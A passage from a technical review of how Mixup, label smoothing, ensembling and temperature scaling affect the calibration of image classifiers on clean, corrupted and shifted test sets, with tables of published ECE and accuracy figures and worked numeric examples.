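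A better temperature would have narrowed the gap, though perhaps not closed it. Mixup's log loss is below that of equal probabilities in all nine image comparisons, and Mixup barely needed temperature scaling. The networks were also unusual, because they were trained to memorise their data, without weight decay or the usual random crops and flips. On clean CIFAR-10, the standard network's ECE after scaling was 22.6 points, nearly all from overconfidence, so it was right on at most about 77% of images. The standard ResNets of Wang and colleagues averaged 94.7% accuracy. Even in these conditions, Mixup did not always have the lower ECE. On SVHN without label noise, its ECE was 9.2 points, compared with 7.0 for the standard network.

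### Soft labels and varied outputs

A related theorem suggests how soft labels could harm recalibration. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) proved in *For Better or For Worse?* that the label-smoothing loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times the variance of the network's output within each class. For Mixup, the variance is taken across blends of the same two classes at the same λ. Both losses therefore push the network towards giving the same probabilities to every image in a class, or to every such blend.

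Standard training also pushes all training images of a class towards the same probability, 100%. But it sets no upper limit on the logits, so an easy image can end up with a larger logit than a hard one even when both have almost 100% confidence. With label smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, the loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by about 4.5, for easy and hard images alike. This supports the earlier suggestion that soft labels erase differences between easy and hard images that temperature scaling would need, although the theorem does not cover calibration and the paper's experiments do not measure it.

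Chidambaram and Ge also proved that, for two-class linear classifiers, both methods rely on whichever features vary least within a class, such as a constant background. In their tests, models trained with Mixup relied on a single marked pixel that identified the class in training, and they failed on test images without it. Such a network could also be confidently wrong when the background changes, but they did not measure its confidence.

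### Whether the theorems conflict with the experiments

The Gaussian theorem is consistent with the recalibration experiments. In the theorem's model, the only calibration error is a wrong overall scale, which temperature scaling removes. The model predicts the large improvements in raw ECE for overconfident networks, the harm from too large an α, and roughly equal ECE after recalibration. The small disadvantage that Wang and colleagues found for Mixup must come from errors the model omits, such as different errors on easy and hard images.

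The overlap theorem and the recalibration experiments disagree more in emphasis than in fact. The theorem covers networks that have heavily memorised their training data, ambiguous classes and a loss that nobody uses at full scale, while Wang and colleagues trained accurate networks on ordinary labels with ordinary Mixup. The error measures also differ. KL divergence ranks classifiers on a given dataset in the same order as log loss. In Wang and colleagues' comparisons, Mixup kept its lead in log loss after temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, but not on SVHN.

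None of this shows that Mixup beats well-fitted temperature scaling on real images with ambiguous labels. A direct test would be to train accurate networks on such images, fit the temperature until the log loss stops falling, and report both log loss and ECE. The overlap experiments come closest to this test, but their temperatures look too poorly fitted to settle the question.

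## Mixup combined with ensembles and label smoothing

Training with Mixup and averaging several networks both reduce overconfidence. In 2020 two groups found that combining them reduces confidence too much, making ensembles of Mixup networks more underconfident than single Mixup networks. Fitting a temperature to the ensemble's averaged output corrects most of this miscalibration. Researchers know much less about training one network with both Mixup and label smoothing, although current ImageNet recipes use the two together.

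### Why averaging lowers confidence

An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. If member m of M gives class k the probability p_k^(m), then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the members' mean confidence, so the two differ only on images where the members disagree about the answer. Accuracy usually rises at the same time, because the members make different mistakes and can outvote one another's errors. For the confidence gap, this means

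$$\text{ensemble's gap} \;\le\; \text{members' average gap} \;-\; \text{gain in accuracy}$$

In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) proved the special case where the members and the ensemble all have a gap of zero. The ensemble then cannot be more accurate than its average member. So if calibrated members form a more accurate ensemble, that ensemble must be underconfident.

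Suppose three networks sort 100 pictures into dogs and cats. Each gives 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80 pictures right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. All three agree on 63 pictures and are right on 59 of them. On the other 37, one network disagrees with the other two, and the majority is right on 26. The ensemble is right on 85 pictures. Its confidence is 80% where the members agree and (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 60% where one dissents. Its mean confidence is 73%, which is 12 points below its accuracy.

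The table keeps the same answers but varies how confident the members are.

| Confidence of each member | Each member's gap | Ensemble's mean confidence | Ensemble's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +15 points | 84% | −1 point |
| 80% | 0 points | 73% | −12 points |
| 67% | −13 points | 63% | −22 points |

Rahaman and Thiery (2020) note in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* that early studies of ensembles mostly used overconfident members. Averaging their predictions improved calibration, and people concluded that it always does. Mixup networks are often already underconfident, and averaging makes this worse.

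Rahaman and Thiery also show what determines the size of the effect. For two classes, let p be the predicted probability of the first class and let y be 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. They define

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr]$$

This score is zero for a calibrated classifier, and among classifiers with the same Brier score it is lower for the less confident ones. Averaging K members with equal weights gives

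$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\text{DC}(p^{(i)}) \;-\; \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^{(i)}-p^{(j)})^2\bigr]$$

The last term is the average squared difference between members' predictions, so the more the members differ, the more the score falls. In the 80% row of the example, each member scores 0 and the ensemble scores −0.06. Ensembles also get their accuracy gains from these differences, so those that gain the most accuracy also tend to lose the most confidence relative to their accuracy.

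### Ensembles of Mixup networks

Wen and colleagues trained 28-layer wide ResNets on the CIFAR sets. They used α = 1, which had given the best result in their search, and tested three kinds of ensemble:

- A deep ensemble of four separately trained networks.
- BatchEnsemble, whose four members share one set of weights and differ only in a few cheap multipliers per layer.
- MC-dropout, which runs one network 20 times with different random units switched off and averages the outputs.

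Mixup improved the accuracy of all three but worsened their calibration. The table gives figures for two of them, first without Mixup and then with it.

| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 96.22% → 96.98% | 1.8 → 6.4 | 81.85% → 83.12% | 2.8 → 9.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.66% → 97.11% | 0.78 → 6.15 | 82.7% → 83.90% | 2.1 → 9.42 |

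The increases are far too large to come from binning error. Wen and colleagues also tried a bias-corrected ECE and a kernel-based measure that needs no bins, and both ranked the methods in the same order. Their reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100 confirm that a single Mixup network was underconfident and that a BatchEnsemble trained with Mixup was more so. A single standard network and a standard BatchEnsemble were not underconfident.

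Rahaman and Thiery found the same with Mixup networks trained on the full CIFAR sets. With MC-dropout, averaging raised ECE from 6.55 to 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and from 4.92 to 9.05 on CIFAR-100. With SWAG, which samples several networks from around the end of one training run, ECE rose from 3.17 to 4.36 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.34 to 5.49 on CIFAR-100. Every network was trained with Mixup, so averaging alone caused the increases.

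Using α = 1 probably worsened the calibration of Wen and colleagues' ensembles. When Ni and colleagues varied α, a single network of similar design was already badly calibrated on CIFAR-10 at α = 1 and much better calibrated at α = 0.1. Wen and colleagues report ensemble calibration only at α = 1, so their results do not show that every Mixup ensemble is badly calibrated.

The effect almost disappeared on ImageNet. For a BatchEnsemble of ResNet-50 networks, Mixup raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and ECE from 2.0% to 2.1%. Wen and colleagues count this as another instance of the problem, but such a small increase in ECE is weak evidence for it.

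One likely reason is that Mixup leaves ImageNet networks better calibrated. *Co-Mixup* (2021), which compares several mixing methods, found that Mixup raised the ECE of a single network on CIFAR-100 from 3.9 to 17.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet from 5.9 to 1.2. An ensemble of nearly calibrated networks would be only mildly underconfident. The two ECEs could also be similar because the error changed direction, from about 2 points of overconfidence to about 2 points of underconfidence.

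### Whether soft labels are the cause

Wen and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from the images themselves. For example, a blurred picture might show a dog or a wolf, and more training data would not settle which. Model uncertainty comes from the limited training set, which many networks can fit equally well. In an ensemble, model uncertainty appears as disagreement between its members' predictions.

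Training with soft labels treats images as ambiguous, although most CIFAR images have one clear label. This can help a single network, which has no other way to account for model uncertainty. In an ensemble, disagreement between members already lowers confidence, so soft labels correct for model uncertainty a second time.

To test whether soft labels alone can worsen ensemble calibration, Wen and colleagues trained the same three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing instead of Mixup. ECE rose with more smoothing, especially once the smoothing coefficient reached 0.2, so soft labels are enough to have this effect even without blended images.

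An ensemble can be underconfident even without soft labels, however. Rahaman and Thiery trained ResNets on all of CIFAR-100 without Mixup and calibrated each one with its own temperature, which reduced the average ECE from 9.8 to 2.1 points. Averaging these networks raised accuracy from 70.8% to 78.4%. A network's gap cannot be larger than its ECE, so by the inequality above the ensemble's gap was at most 2.1 − 7.6 = −5.5 points, which means it was underconfident by at least 5.5 points. Its log loss was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for an ensemble of the same networks without temperature scaling.

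Any method that brings the members close to calibration therefore leaves the ensemble underconfident if it is more accurate than its members. Soft labels are one such method, and with a large α they make the members themselves underconfident before averaging. This explanation does not depend on which kind of uncertainty the labels represent.

AugMix, which keeps hard labels, gives mixed evidence for Wen and colleagues' explanation. The CIFAR-10 result fits it, with AugMix slightly lowering a deep ensemble's ECE from 0.78 to 0.59 points. On CIFAR-100, however, AugMix raised the deep ensemble's ECE from 2.1 to 5.13 points. BatchEnsemble with AugMix had an ECE of 1.02 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.96 on CIFAR-100, so the large increase appeared only in the deep ensemble.

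Soft labels cannot explain that increase. AugMix may have brought the members close to calibration by itself, so that averaging their predictions made the ensemble underconfident, but Wen and colleagues do not report the direction of the error. Their claim that AugMix is the best-calibrated augmentation for deep ensembles holds among the mixing methods they compared, but on CIFAR-100 a deep ensemble trained with only ordinary flips and crops was better calibrated than one trained with any of those methods.

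### Mixing only the overconfident classes

To keep Mixup's accuracy without the underconfidence, Wen and colleagues proposed confidence-adjusted Mixup, or CAMixup. It turns Mixup on and off for each class during training:

1. After each epoch, measure the accuracy and mean confidence for each class on held-out images. For the CIFAR sets, they set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images.
2. If a class's confidence is at least as high as its accuracy, apply Mixup to its images in the next epoch.
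3. If its accuracy is higher than its confidence, train on its images without mixing.

As a formula, the rule for class i is

$$\lambda_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if accuracy} > \text{confidence} \\ \lambda & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here λᵢ = 0 means "no mixing". (In the Mixup formula itself, λ = 0 would replace the image with its partner.)

With BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, CAMixup mixed easy classes such as cars and ships in fewer than 10% of the 250 epochs, but mixed cats and dogs, which networks often confuse, in more than 80%. The table gives the resulting ECEs in points, and those for AugMix and its combinations.

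| Training | BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMixup | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.92 | 5.22 |
| AugMix | 1.02 | 2.96 | 0.59 | 5.13 |
| AugMix with Mixup | 1.71 | 4.19 | 2.71 | 6.86 |
| AugMix with CAMixup | 0.45 | 2.35 | 1.89 | 5.29 |

CAMixup calibrated BatchEnsemble better than training without Mixup did and kept almost all of Mixup's accuracy gain. On ImageNet it lowered ECE to 1.5 points, with 77.4% accuracy. Mixup ensembles were well calibrated on corrupted images, where networks tend to be overconfident, and CAMixup mostly kept that benefit.

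CAMixup only partly corrected the miscalibration that Mixup caused in deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10, their ECE was 1.92 points with CAMixup, compared with 6.15 with Mixup and 0.78 without mixing. On CIFAR-100, it was 5.22 points with CAMixup and 2.1 without mixing. Wen and colleagues suggest that CAMixup has more to correct in deep ensembles because Mixup harms them more than it harms BatchEnsemble. That is true when they combine Mixup with AugMix, but with Mixup alone the deep ensembles had slightly lower ECEs than BatchEnsemble on both datasets.

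Another possible explanation follows from the inequality. The members of a deep ensemble are trained separately, so CAMixup presumably adjusts each one according to its own confidence. Even if it calibrates every member perfectly, averaging will make the ensemble underconfident, as in the middle row of the example. BatchEnsemble members share most of their weights and probably disagree less, so averaging reduces their confidence less.

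The rule is also likely to be wrong about some CIFAR-100 classes. With 2,500 held-out images, each class has only about 25. At 80% accuracy, the measured accuracy of a class has a standard error of 8 points, which can easily exceed the gap used to decide whether to mix. The rule uses the same images after every epoch, so the error does not average out over training.

Wen and colleagues also tried deciding image by image whether to apply Mixup. They counted how often the network "forgot" each training image, by misclassifying it after getting it right, and mixed only images with counts above the median. This beat the class-based rule on most measures on CIFAR-10, but the improvement did not carry over to CIFAR-100.

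### Fitting the temperature after averaging

The held-out labels that CAMixup needs could instead be used to fit a temperature. Rahaman and Thiery took this approach, mainly for small training sets, where single networks are most overconfident and training many of them is practical. They trained ensembles of 30 networks with α = 1. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Mixup cut the ECE of a single ResNet-18 from 20.7 to about 7 points, but averaging the 30 Mixup networks raised it to 13.9.

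The table gives ECE in points for Mixup networks on five datasets. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the retinopathy set contains retinal photographs.

| Dataset and number of images | Single network | Ensemble | Ensemble, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 7.31 | 13.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 5.4 | 17.8 | 2.1 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, 5,000 | 2.96 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
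| Imagenette, 1,000 | 14.45 | 18.2 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, 500 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 |

The inequality helps explain these increases. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised accuracy from 46.8% to 55.3%. If the networks were underconfident throughout, 5.4 of the ensemble's 17.8 points of calibration error were already present in its members, 8.5 came from the gain in accuracy and about 4 came from the drop in confidence. On Imagenette, accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, and most of the ensemble's error came from its members' own underconfidence.

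A few networks are enough to worsen calibration. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose from 7.31 points for one network to 12.37 for four, but only to 13.87 for fifteen. Averaging still improved the probabilities overall. Log loss fell from 1.04 to 0.96 with the 30-network ensemble, and to 0.92 after temperature scaling.

Rahaman and Thiery compared four procedures: averaging the networks' predictions without calibration, calibrating each network before averaging, fitting one shared temperature while averaging, and averaging before calibrating. The last two performed about equally well and beat the others. The best temperature was always below 1 because the averaged predictions were underconfident.

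The three dog-and-cat networks show why the order of calibration and averaging matters. In the row where each has 67% confidence, calibrating them first with a temperature of 0.5 raises each network's confidence to 80%, which matches its accuracy. Averaging them then gives the middle row of the table, where the ensemble is right on 85% of pictures but has only 73% confidence.

Averaging the members' predictions first gives the ensemble 67% confidence where the members agree and 56% where one differs. A temperature of 0.25 raises these to 94% and 71%. The ensemble is then almost perfectly calibrated, because it is right on 59 of the 63 pictures where the members agree (94%) and 26 of the other 37 (70%).

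The temperature can be applied before or after averaging, as long as it is chosen to calibrate the averaged output. Rahaman and Thiery apply a shared temperature to the members that leaves them slightly overconfident, so that averaging brings the ensemble close to calibration. Wu and Gales found little difference between scaling before and after averaging. For wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, their ensemble's ECE was 3.22 points without scaling, 1.88 with separate temperatures for the members and 1.82 with one temperature for the average. They apparently chose the members' temperatures to minimise the ensemble's error, which would explain the similar results.

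Mixup remained useful after this correction. On the small CIFAR-10 set, calibrated ensembles of Mixup networks did better than calibrated ensembles trained with only standard augmentation. However, the final ECE varied with the choice of held-out images used to fit the temperature. Rahaman and Thiery held out only 50 images for CIFAR-10, where the ECE was 4.9 points with a standard deviation of 2.9. With 300 for CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was 0.5. Fitting the temperature on the training images did not work, even with a different amount of Mixup applied to those images.

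A short search found no ensemble study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats these experiments. The direct evidence therefore comes from convolutional networks trained around 2020, and how much Mixup affects ensembles of vision transformers is unknown.

### Mixup and label smoothing in one network

Combining Mixup with label smoothing softens the labels twice. With K classes and a smoothing share s, the training label becomes

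$$\tilde{y} = (1-s)\bigl[\lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B\bigr] + \frac{s}{K}$$

On ImageNet, label smoothing of 0.1 or Mixup at α = 0.2 alone would give the leading class about 0.90 of the label on average, and using both reduces this to about 0.81. If each method alone brings a network close to calibration, the two together will probably make it underconfident.

The labels alone do not show the size of the joint effect of Mixup and label smoothing, because Mixup's blended images partly offset its soft labels. Measuring it would require training the same network with neither method, each alone, and both. A short search found no such measurement. Thulasidasan and colleagues compared the methods only as alternatives. Wen and colleagues cite their ECEs for ResNet-50 on ImageNet as 1.8 points with label smoothing and 3.2 with Mixup.

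Evidence from other networks is indirect. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020), a study of ensembles, found that its models were often slightly underconfident and conjectured that label smoothing was the reason. Calibrating the models before averaging their outputs had little effect on the ensembles' performance. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that networks trained on labelled images were slightly underconfident, while CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions, were overconfident.

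The underconfidence can be much larger. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested released networks on ImageNet and found that three recent designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate and had an ECE of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated before scaling, with an ECE of 3.8 points that scaling reduced to 2.1.

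Soft labels could have caused this, but Hekler and colleagues also list differences in architecture, pretraining data and other parts of training as possible causes, and they did not separate the effects. Their results show that strong modern networks can be underconfident even before their predictions are averaged, so an ensemble of such networks is likely to need a temperature below 1.

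## Calibration on corrupted and shifted images

Mixup's calibration results look best on images that differ from the training set. Ensembles that Mixup made badly underconfident on clean photographs became better calibrated on corrupted ones. This seems to be mainly because standard networks are far too confident on corrupted images, so lowering confidence everywhere cancels part of the error. Fitting a temperature on clean images removes much of this advantage, and most of what remains comes from Mixup's higher accuracy.

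### The test sets and the 2019 benchmark

The usual corrupted test sets are CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which each contain 15 corruptions at five strengths. Papers usually report an average over all 75 combinations, which mixes barely altered images with heavily damaged ones.

Other test sets contain natural shifts. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 contain newly collected photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and ImageNet-V2 is a similar new collection for the ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, origami and toys, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because networks misclassify them. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so chance can add about a percentage point to a calibration error measured on it. Averaging over several training runs does not remove this noise, because every run is tested on the same images.

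*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of calibration under shift. It did not test Mixup, but its results explain why Mixup might help. The study trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 corrupted versions of its test set (16 corruptions at five strengths). The table gives the quartiles of ECE, in points, across the 80 versions.

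| Dataset and method | Quarter | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet, ensemble of ten | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

A temperature fitted on clean images reduced calibration error on corrupted images, but the error remained large on the most severely corrupted ones. On a third dataset, of ad clicks, the fitted temperature made calibration slightly worse under shift.

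Calibration error grows on corrupted images because confidence falls much more slowly than accuracy. *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a standard 28-layer wide ResNet was right on 96.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 76.6% of corrupted ones, while its calibration error (AdaECE) rose from 2.3 to 15.9 points. If all of that calibration error is overconfidence, the network's mean confidence fell only from about 98% to 93%.

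### Mixup on corrupted CIFAR images

Wen and colleagues tested their ensembles on the corrupted CIFAR sets. The table gives accuracy and then ECE in points. Their variant, CAMixup, mixes only the classes on which the network is overconfident.

| Training | BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10-C | BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100-C | Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10-C | Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 77.5%, 12.9 | 54.1%, 19.1 | 76.8%, 9.8 | 54.1%, 13.8 |
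| Mixup | 80.0%, 9.3 | 59.3%, 8.8 | 83.3%, 8.0 | 61.0%, 8.9 |
| CAMixup | 81.1%, 9.7 | 59.7%, 8.9 | 83.0%, 4.4 | 59.2%, 8.6 |

Mixup raised the ECE of these four ensembles by 4.6 to 7.3 points on clean images but lowered it by 1.8 to 10.3 points on corrupted ones. Wen and colleagues explain that models tend to become overconfident as the corruption gets stronger, so a push towards underconfidence does no harm there.

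The size of the benefit depends on how calibration error is measured. With a kernel-based measure that needs no bins, Mixup lowered BatchEnsemble's error on CIFAR-10-C only slightly, from 0.026 to 0.024, while CAMixup lowered it to 0.019.

Single networks show the same reversal between clean and corrupted images. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with each of several methods. They measured root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root. RMS error gives large gaps more weight than ECE does and is never smaller than ECE computed with the same bins. The table gives averages over the four networks. Adversarial training, in the fourth row, uses images altered to fool the network.

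| Training | RMS error, clean | RMS error, corrupted | Images misclassified, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7 points | 23.0 points | 29.0% |
| Mixup | 13.9 points | 11.4 points | 23.5% |
| CutMix | 4.2 points | 19.6 points | 30.3% |
| Adversarial training | 11.0 points | 11.9 points | 27.2% |
| AugMix | 3.6 points | 8.5 points | 12.5% |

All four Mixup networks were better calibrated on corrupted images than on clean ones. This is probably because their confidence is too low on clean images and happens to be closer to their accuracy on corrupted ones, rather than because they estimate uncertainty better there.

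Adversarial training had a similar effect. It halved the RMS calibration error on corrupted images and nearly doubled it on clean ones, although it hardly improved accuracy on the corrupted images. CutMix did not have this effect even though it also softens the labels, so soft labels alone do not determine how much a method lowers confidence.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the Mixup networks had a weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) than the others, 0.0001 instead of 0.0005. Hendrycks and colleagues also used small bins of 100 predictions, so chance could contribute up to about 2 points to the figures for clean images. Neither issue could plausibly account for differences of 8 to 12 points.

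*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with a 40-layer wide ResNet. On CIFAR-100-C, Mixup cut the RMS calibration error from 31.2 to 13.0 points but reduced the share of misclassified images only from 50.0% to 48.0%. Because accuracy rose so little, most of the improvement in calibration must have come from lower confidence.

### Better uncertainty or a lucky offset

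In this invented example, lower confidence worsens calibration on clean images but improves it on corrupted ones. Suppose three networks are equally accurate. The second is 10 points less confident than the first everywhere. The third network's confidence drops only where it makes more mistakes. Confidence gaps are in brackets.

| Test images | Accuracy | Standard network | Same, minus 10 points | Confidence follows accuracy |
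|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 97% (+2) | 87% (−8) | 95% (0) |
| Mildly corrupted | 85% | 94% (+9) | 84% (−1) | 86% (+1) |
| Severely corrupted | 65% | 88% (+23) | 78% (+13) | 68% (+3) |

On the two corrupted sets, the average error falls from 16 points for the standard network to 7 for the second. However, the second network's confidence is no more sensitive to how hard an image is. From clean to severely corrupted images, both networks' confidence drops by 9 points, while accuracy drops by 30. Only the third network's uncertainty estimates are better in a useful sense.

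An average ECE over corrupted images does not distinguish an offset from a real improvement, but three other measurements can:

- **The signed gap at each strength.** An offset shows up as underconfidence on clean images that turns into overconfidence as the corruption gets stronger. If confidence follows accuracy, the gap stays near zero throughout.
- **Calibration under shift after a correction fitted on clean images.** In the example, this lowers the standard network's confidence by 2 points and raises the second network's by 8. Both then have gaps of +7 and +21 on the corrupted sets, so the second network's advantage is gone.
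- **Calibration after a correction fitted on corrupted images.** The best single shift for the two corrupted sets leaves the first two networks 7 points underconfident on the mild set and 7 points overconfident on the severe one. It leaves the third network only 1 point off on each.

Neither temperature scaling nor Mixup shifts every confidence by the same amount, so real results will be less uniform.

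Mixup can also lower confidence too much on corrupted images. It raised the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' deep ensemble on CIFAR-10-C by 6.5 points but lowered its ECE by only 1.8, to 8.0. If those 8 points were all overconfidence, the ensemble's mean confidence on corrupted images would be about 91%, roughly the same as on clean images, where it was 97.1% accurate and underconfident by about 6 points. Its confidence on corrupted images is almost certainly lower than that, so part of the 8 points is probably underconfidence, most likely on the milder corruptions. CAMixup, which leaves ensembles less underconfident, had an ECE of 4.4 points at nearly the same accuracy.

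### Shifted images after clean-image temperature scaling

Pinto and colleagues report calibration before and after fitting a temperature on clean held-out images, so readers can check for an offset. They used a 28-layer wide ResNet (WRN) and a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with five runs of each. They chose α for accuracy, which gave 0.3 on the CIFAR sets and 0.1 on ImageNet. The table gives AdaECE before and after temperature scaling and Mixup's accuracy gain, all in points.

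| Network and test images | Standard | Mixup | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN, CIFAR-10-C | 15.92 → 12.62 | 7.93 → 7.93 | 5.1 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10.1 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 7.22 → 4.39 | 0.6 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10.2 | 11.00 → 8.81 | 6.58 → 7.44 | 1.8 |
| WRN, CIFAR-100-C | 17.38 → 9.94 | 16.54 → 10.45 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10-C | 17.30 → 12.29 | 11.35 → 10.75 | 3.5 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10.1 | 7.39 → 4.36 | 4.05 → 5.72 | 1.5 |
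| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10.2 | 12.24 → 8.89 | 7.72 → 10.59 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100-C | 25.17 → 19.76 | 21.52 → 12.63 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 20.48 → 13.56 | 14.70 → 12.08 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | 52.30 → 44.90 | 47.41 → 44.63 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-V2 | 9.58 → 4.13 | 6.46 → 4.28 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-Sketch | 22.94 → 14.48 | 18.26 → 15.26 | 1.6 |

Mixup was better calibrated in 11 of the 12 comparisons before temperature scaling and in six afterwards. On the four ImageNet sets, its lead of 3 to 6 points shrank to 1.5 points on ImageNet-R and 0.3 on ImageNet-A, and Mixup fell slightly behind on the other two. An offset would produce largely this pattern.

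The mechanism is clearest on CIFAR-10.2. The standard ResNet-50 was overconfident on clean images, so its fitted temperature was 1.51. This lowered its confidence on all images and reduced its calibration error on the new photographs from 12.24 to 8.89 points. The Mixup ResNet-50 was underconfident on clean images, so its fitted temperature was 0.82, which raised its confidence on all images and increased its calibration error on the new photographs from 7.72 to 10.59 points.

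Fitting a temperature below 1 on clean images is therefore likely to increase overconfidence on shifted ones. The same risk applies to the ensembles of Mixup networks described earlier, whose best temperatures were all below 1. If shifted images are likely in deployment, the held-out set should include some, or the user may prefer to leave a mildly underconfident network without temperature scaling.

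After temperature scaling, the wide ResNet's AdaECE on CIFAR-10-C was still 4.7 points lower with Mixup than with standard training. Higher accuracy can explain the whole difference. If both networks are overconfident on those images, accuracy plus AdaECE gives their mean confidence, which is 89.2% for the standard network and 89.6% for the Mixup network, while the Mixup network's accuracy is 5.1 points higher. By this arithmetic, the scaled Mixup network is at least as confident as the standard one in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Mixup still makes those networks' probabilities more trustworthy on CIFAR-10-C, but it does so by raising their accuracy rather than lowering their confidence.

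The exception is ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-C, where Mixup led by 7.1 points but raised accuracy by only 3.3. Temperature scaling seems to have failed for the Mixup network, because its AdaECE on clean images was still 7.47 points afterwards, compared with 2.94 for the standard network. If that remaining error was underconfidence, the Mixup network was still biased towards low confidence when it was tested on corrupted images, and its large lead is not evidence of better uncertainty.

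Some of the unscaled figures are also doubtful. The wide ResNet's 7.93 on CIFAR-10-C is the same before and after scaling, although the fitted temperature of 0.73 should have changed it. The 7.47 on clean CIFAR-100 images is also the same before and after. The scaled figures are probably the correct ones, because the paper's separate results for ordinary ECE after scaling are close to them (7.54 and 7.49). The ImageNet and CIFAR-10.2 results do not depend on either number.

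Pinto and colleagues proposed RegMixup, which adds the ordinary loss on unmixed images to the Mixup loss. After temperature scaling, RegMixup was better calibrated than Mixup in eight of the 12 comparisons on shifted images. It was worse on CIFAR-10-C with both networks (with the wide ResNet, its calibration error was 9.08 points against Mixup's 7.93) but better on every set of newly collected photographs. On CIFAR-10.2, for example, its error was 6.83 points with the wide ResNet and 6.74 with ResNet-50.

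### AugMix, PixMix and combinations with Mixup

If Mixup's advantage under corruption is mostly an offset, methods that keep hard labels should be able to match or beat it by improving recognition. AugMix largely does this. In the AugMix paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, AugMix had a lower RMS calibration error than Mixup on corrupted images and misclassified about half as many of them. It also did not worsen calibration on clean images.

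AugMix has an advantage on these tests, however, because it trains on altered images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every alteration that overlaps with the test corruptions, including changes of contrast, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur. Pinto and colleagues still suspect that AugMix benefits because synthetic alterations generally resemble one another. In their experiments, AugMix raised the wide ResNet's accuracy by 13.4 points on CIFAR-10-C but by only about 1 point each on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2.

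After temperature scaling, AugMix had an AdaECE of 4.56 points on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 12.62 for the standard network and 7.93 for Mixup. On CIFAR-10.2, AugMix had 8.33 points, close to the standard network's 8.81 and worse than Mixup's 7.44. On CIFAR-100-C, its AdaECE of 12.15 points was worse than both of theirs, despite its much higher accuracy. On the four shifted ImageNet sets, AugMix was better calibrated than both after scaling, though often by less than a point.

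PixMix also keeps the label hard. It blends training photographs with fractals and with images generated to activate particular units of a network, none of which belong to any class. The table gives RMS calibration error in points from Hendrycks and colleagues' PixMix experiments. ImageNet-C-bar uses a different set of corruptions from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix without its additional loss term to save memory, so the AugMix results may understate how well the full method works.

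| Test images | Standard | Mixup | CutMix | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 22.7 | 12.1 | 18.6 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 31.2 | 13.0 | 29.3 | 18.8 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, clean | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
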